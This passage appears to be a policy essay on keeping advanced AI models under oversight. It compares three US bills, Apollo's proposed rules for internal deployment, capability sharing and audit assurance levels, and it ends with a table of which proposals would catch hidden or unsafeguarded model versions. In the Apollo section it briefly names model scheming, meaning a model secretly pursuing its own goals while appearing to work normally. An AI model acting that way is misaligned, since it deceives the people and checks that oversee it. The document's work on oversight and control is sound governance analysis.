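In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) writes that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open an option he calls "plan C". Companies that care about safety would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Vitalik, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this amounts to an openly domineering race for power, because in both cases a group decides that it is good and should therefore get the dangerous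 technology first.

Plan C also depends on the company being careful with the model during the wait. Gioino reports that Alan Chan and his colleague Sam Manning have said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Withholding a model reduces the danger from outsiders, but the public then has to trust the company's staff, its leaders and the model itself. Withholding it would also give those leaders the exclusive access that Forethought warned about.

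### Three bills before Congress

In his essay, Amodei also proposes requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. He would also let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports these ideas, but expects disputes over the government's decisions because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

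Three bills would put some of these proposals into law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
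| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Internal use | July version allowed the government to suspend development | Approval applies to release | Tests required before internal use |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, for models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

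SAFE deals most directly with private versions because it would have government evaluators test a model before staff could use it. It would also let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media supports a similar approach. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

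The main problem with SAFE is the delay. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If AI keeps improving at twice its old pace, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

MONITOR would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would help if the public version were unsafe, but it could also widen the release gap. If a company had to wait for permission to sell Heron but could use it internally without permission, it would have another reason to keep Heron private. Patel's rule would counter that incentive, because the company could not use Heron to help build its successor until it had approval to sell Heron. The two measures would probably work better together than alone.

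FRONTIER has had the most visible support from industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed its requirement for outside reviews. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", arguing that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology (statement in Capitol Releases). Competition could make verifiers quicker and more skilled, but if companies could choose their own verifier, it could also favour the most lenient one unless verifiers were held accountable for what they missed.

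The bill has changed considerably since July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republicans and three Democrats as backers of the original. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on. SAFE is now the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

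Any of these bills would need enough capable inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said in June that an earlier proposal for federal checks would bind companies only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to examine every frontier release. The institute suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there were only about five frontier companies.

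Inspectors inside a company would also need more than an ordinary employee's access to find a secret version. Most of Heron's engineers would not know that ten executives had a copy without safeguards. An evaluator with the same access would not know either, unless the company had to hand over a full inventory of its models and records of who used them.

### Apollo's rules for internal use

Companies could adopt some controls without waiting for Congress. Stix and colleagues took chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation as models, because these industries restrict how staff handle dangerous products whether or not anyone ever sells them. Their recommendations for AI companies are meant to work in layers:

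- **Safety tests before internal use.** Companies would check whether a model was scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to work normally, and prepare controls in case it was.
- **A written usage policy.** Access would depend on what each person needed for their job and possibly on a security clearance.
- **A team and a board.** An Internal Deployment Team would monitor use and enforce the policy, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about access.
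- **Limited disclosure.** Cleared staff and government agencies would get a system card before the company began using a model internally.
- **Emergency plans.** Companies and governments would agree in advance on what to do after a serious incident or a whistleblower's warning.

Suppose an executive asks for Heron without its classifiers. Under the policy, the executive would have to give a reason, the team would check whether a more restricted version would do, and the board could refuse. If the board agreed, the team would record and monitor the use. This would be much better than an informal request to an engineer, who might find it hard to say no.

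An approval rule would be much less useful if the chief executive could dismiss the board or exempt senior staff from monitoring. A requirement to inform a government agency would help, because executives would also have to deceive people outside the company.

### Sharing the strongest abilities

Forethought recommends that companies give several independent parties access to their models' abilities, so that no small group has sole access, and that they share information about what the models can do and how the company uses its computing power. For Heron, this might mean giving the legislature, the courts and outside safety researchers a version as capable as the one the company's leaders use. If a president got legal advice from Heron about weaknesses in the constitution, the president's opponents could then ask Heron how to defend it.

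Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends that companies make their security strong enough to stop even senior executives from getting models without guardrails.

Sharing a model increases the risk of misuse, since each new user could misuse it or lose control of an account. Sharing also works only if the versions are equal. A legislature with a fully filtered Heron would be at a disadvantage against an executive using a version without filters. Project Glasswing shows the promise of sharing, since it gave many organisations a powerful ability, but also the limits, since Anthropic chose which organisations received it.

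Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power, but argues that some, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, would be harder to remove. It also suggests that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. Sharing could reduce that opportunity even if it did not expose a secret version, because the version would give its owner less of an advantage.

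### Audits that state how deep they go

An audit of a whole company can cover model versions that are missing from its system cards. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants audits to be mandatory and independent. But an audit could mean reading the documents a company provides or searching its data centres for undisclosed models, and the coalition did not specify in its letter which kind it wants.

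Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance that can help specify what an audit should be able to detect. A second-level audit could expose a swap like the one involving Llama 4 Maverick, but only a fourth-level audit could detect ten executives using the ordinary weights without safeguards.

The danger is that people will assume "audited" means the fourth level, which auditors hired this month will not be able to provide. Cost is a weaker objection, because any developer large enough to face California's heaviest duties could afford a second-level audit. A law could require every audit report to state its level, and could raise the required level as methods improve.

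### Which private versions each proposal would catch

The table shows how the proposals would apply to an unreleased model used by staff, a client's version with fewer safeguards, a test version that differs from the one on sale, and the executives' secret Heron. The entries are judgements because most of the proposals have not been tried.

| Proposal | Staff | Client | Test | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
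| Waiting period | Limits research use, but does not reveal the model | No | No | No |
| Public release first | Yes, if it helps build a successor | No | No | No, if ordinary Heron is already public |
| Outside verifiers (FRONTIER, MONITOR) | Only if they examine internal models | Only if they examine clients' versions | Yes, if they compare it with the product | Unlikely |
| Government evaluators (SAFE) | Yes, before staff use it | Yes, if each version needs a test | Yes, if they compare it with the product | Only with full inventories and logs |
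| Usage policy and oversight board | Yes, but the public may not learn of it | No | No | Only if executives cannot overrule the board |
| Sharing with independent parties | Reduces the advantage | Reduces the advantage | No | Reduces the advantage, but does not reveal the version |
| Lowest-level audit | If the company discloses it | If the company discloses it | If the company discloses it | No |
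| Highest-level audit, once feasible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
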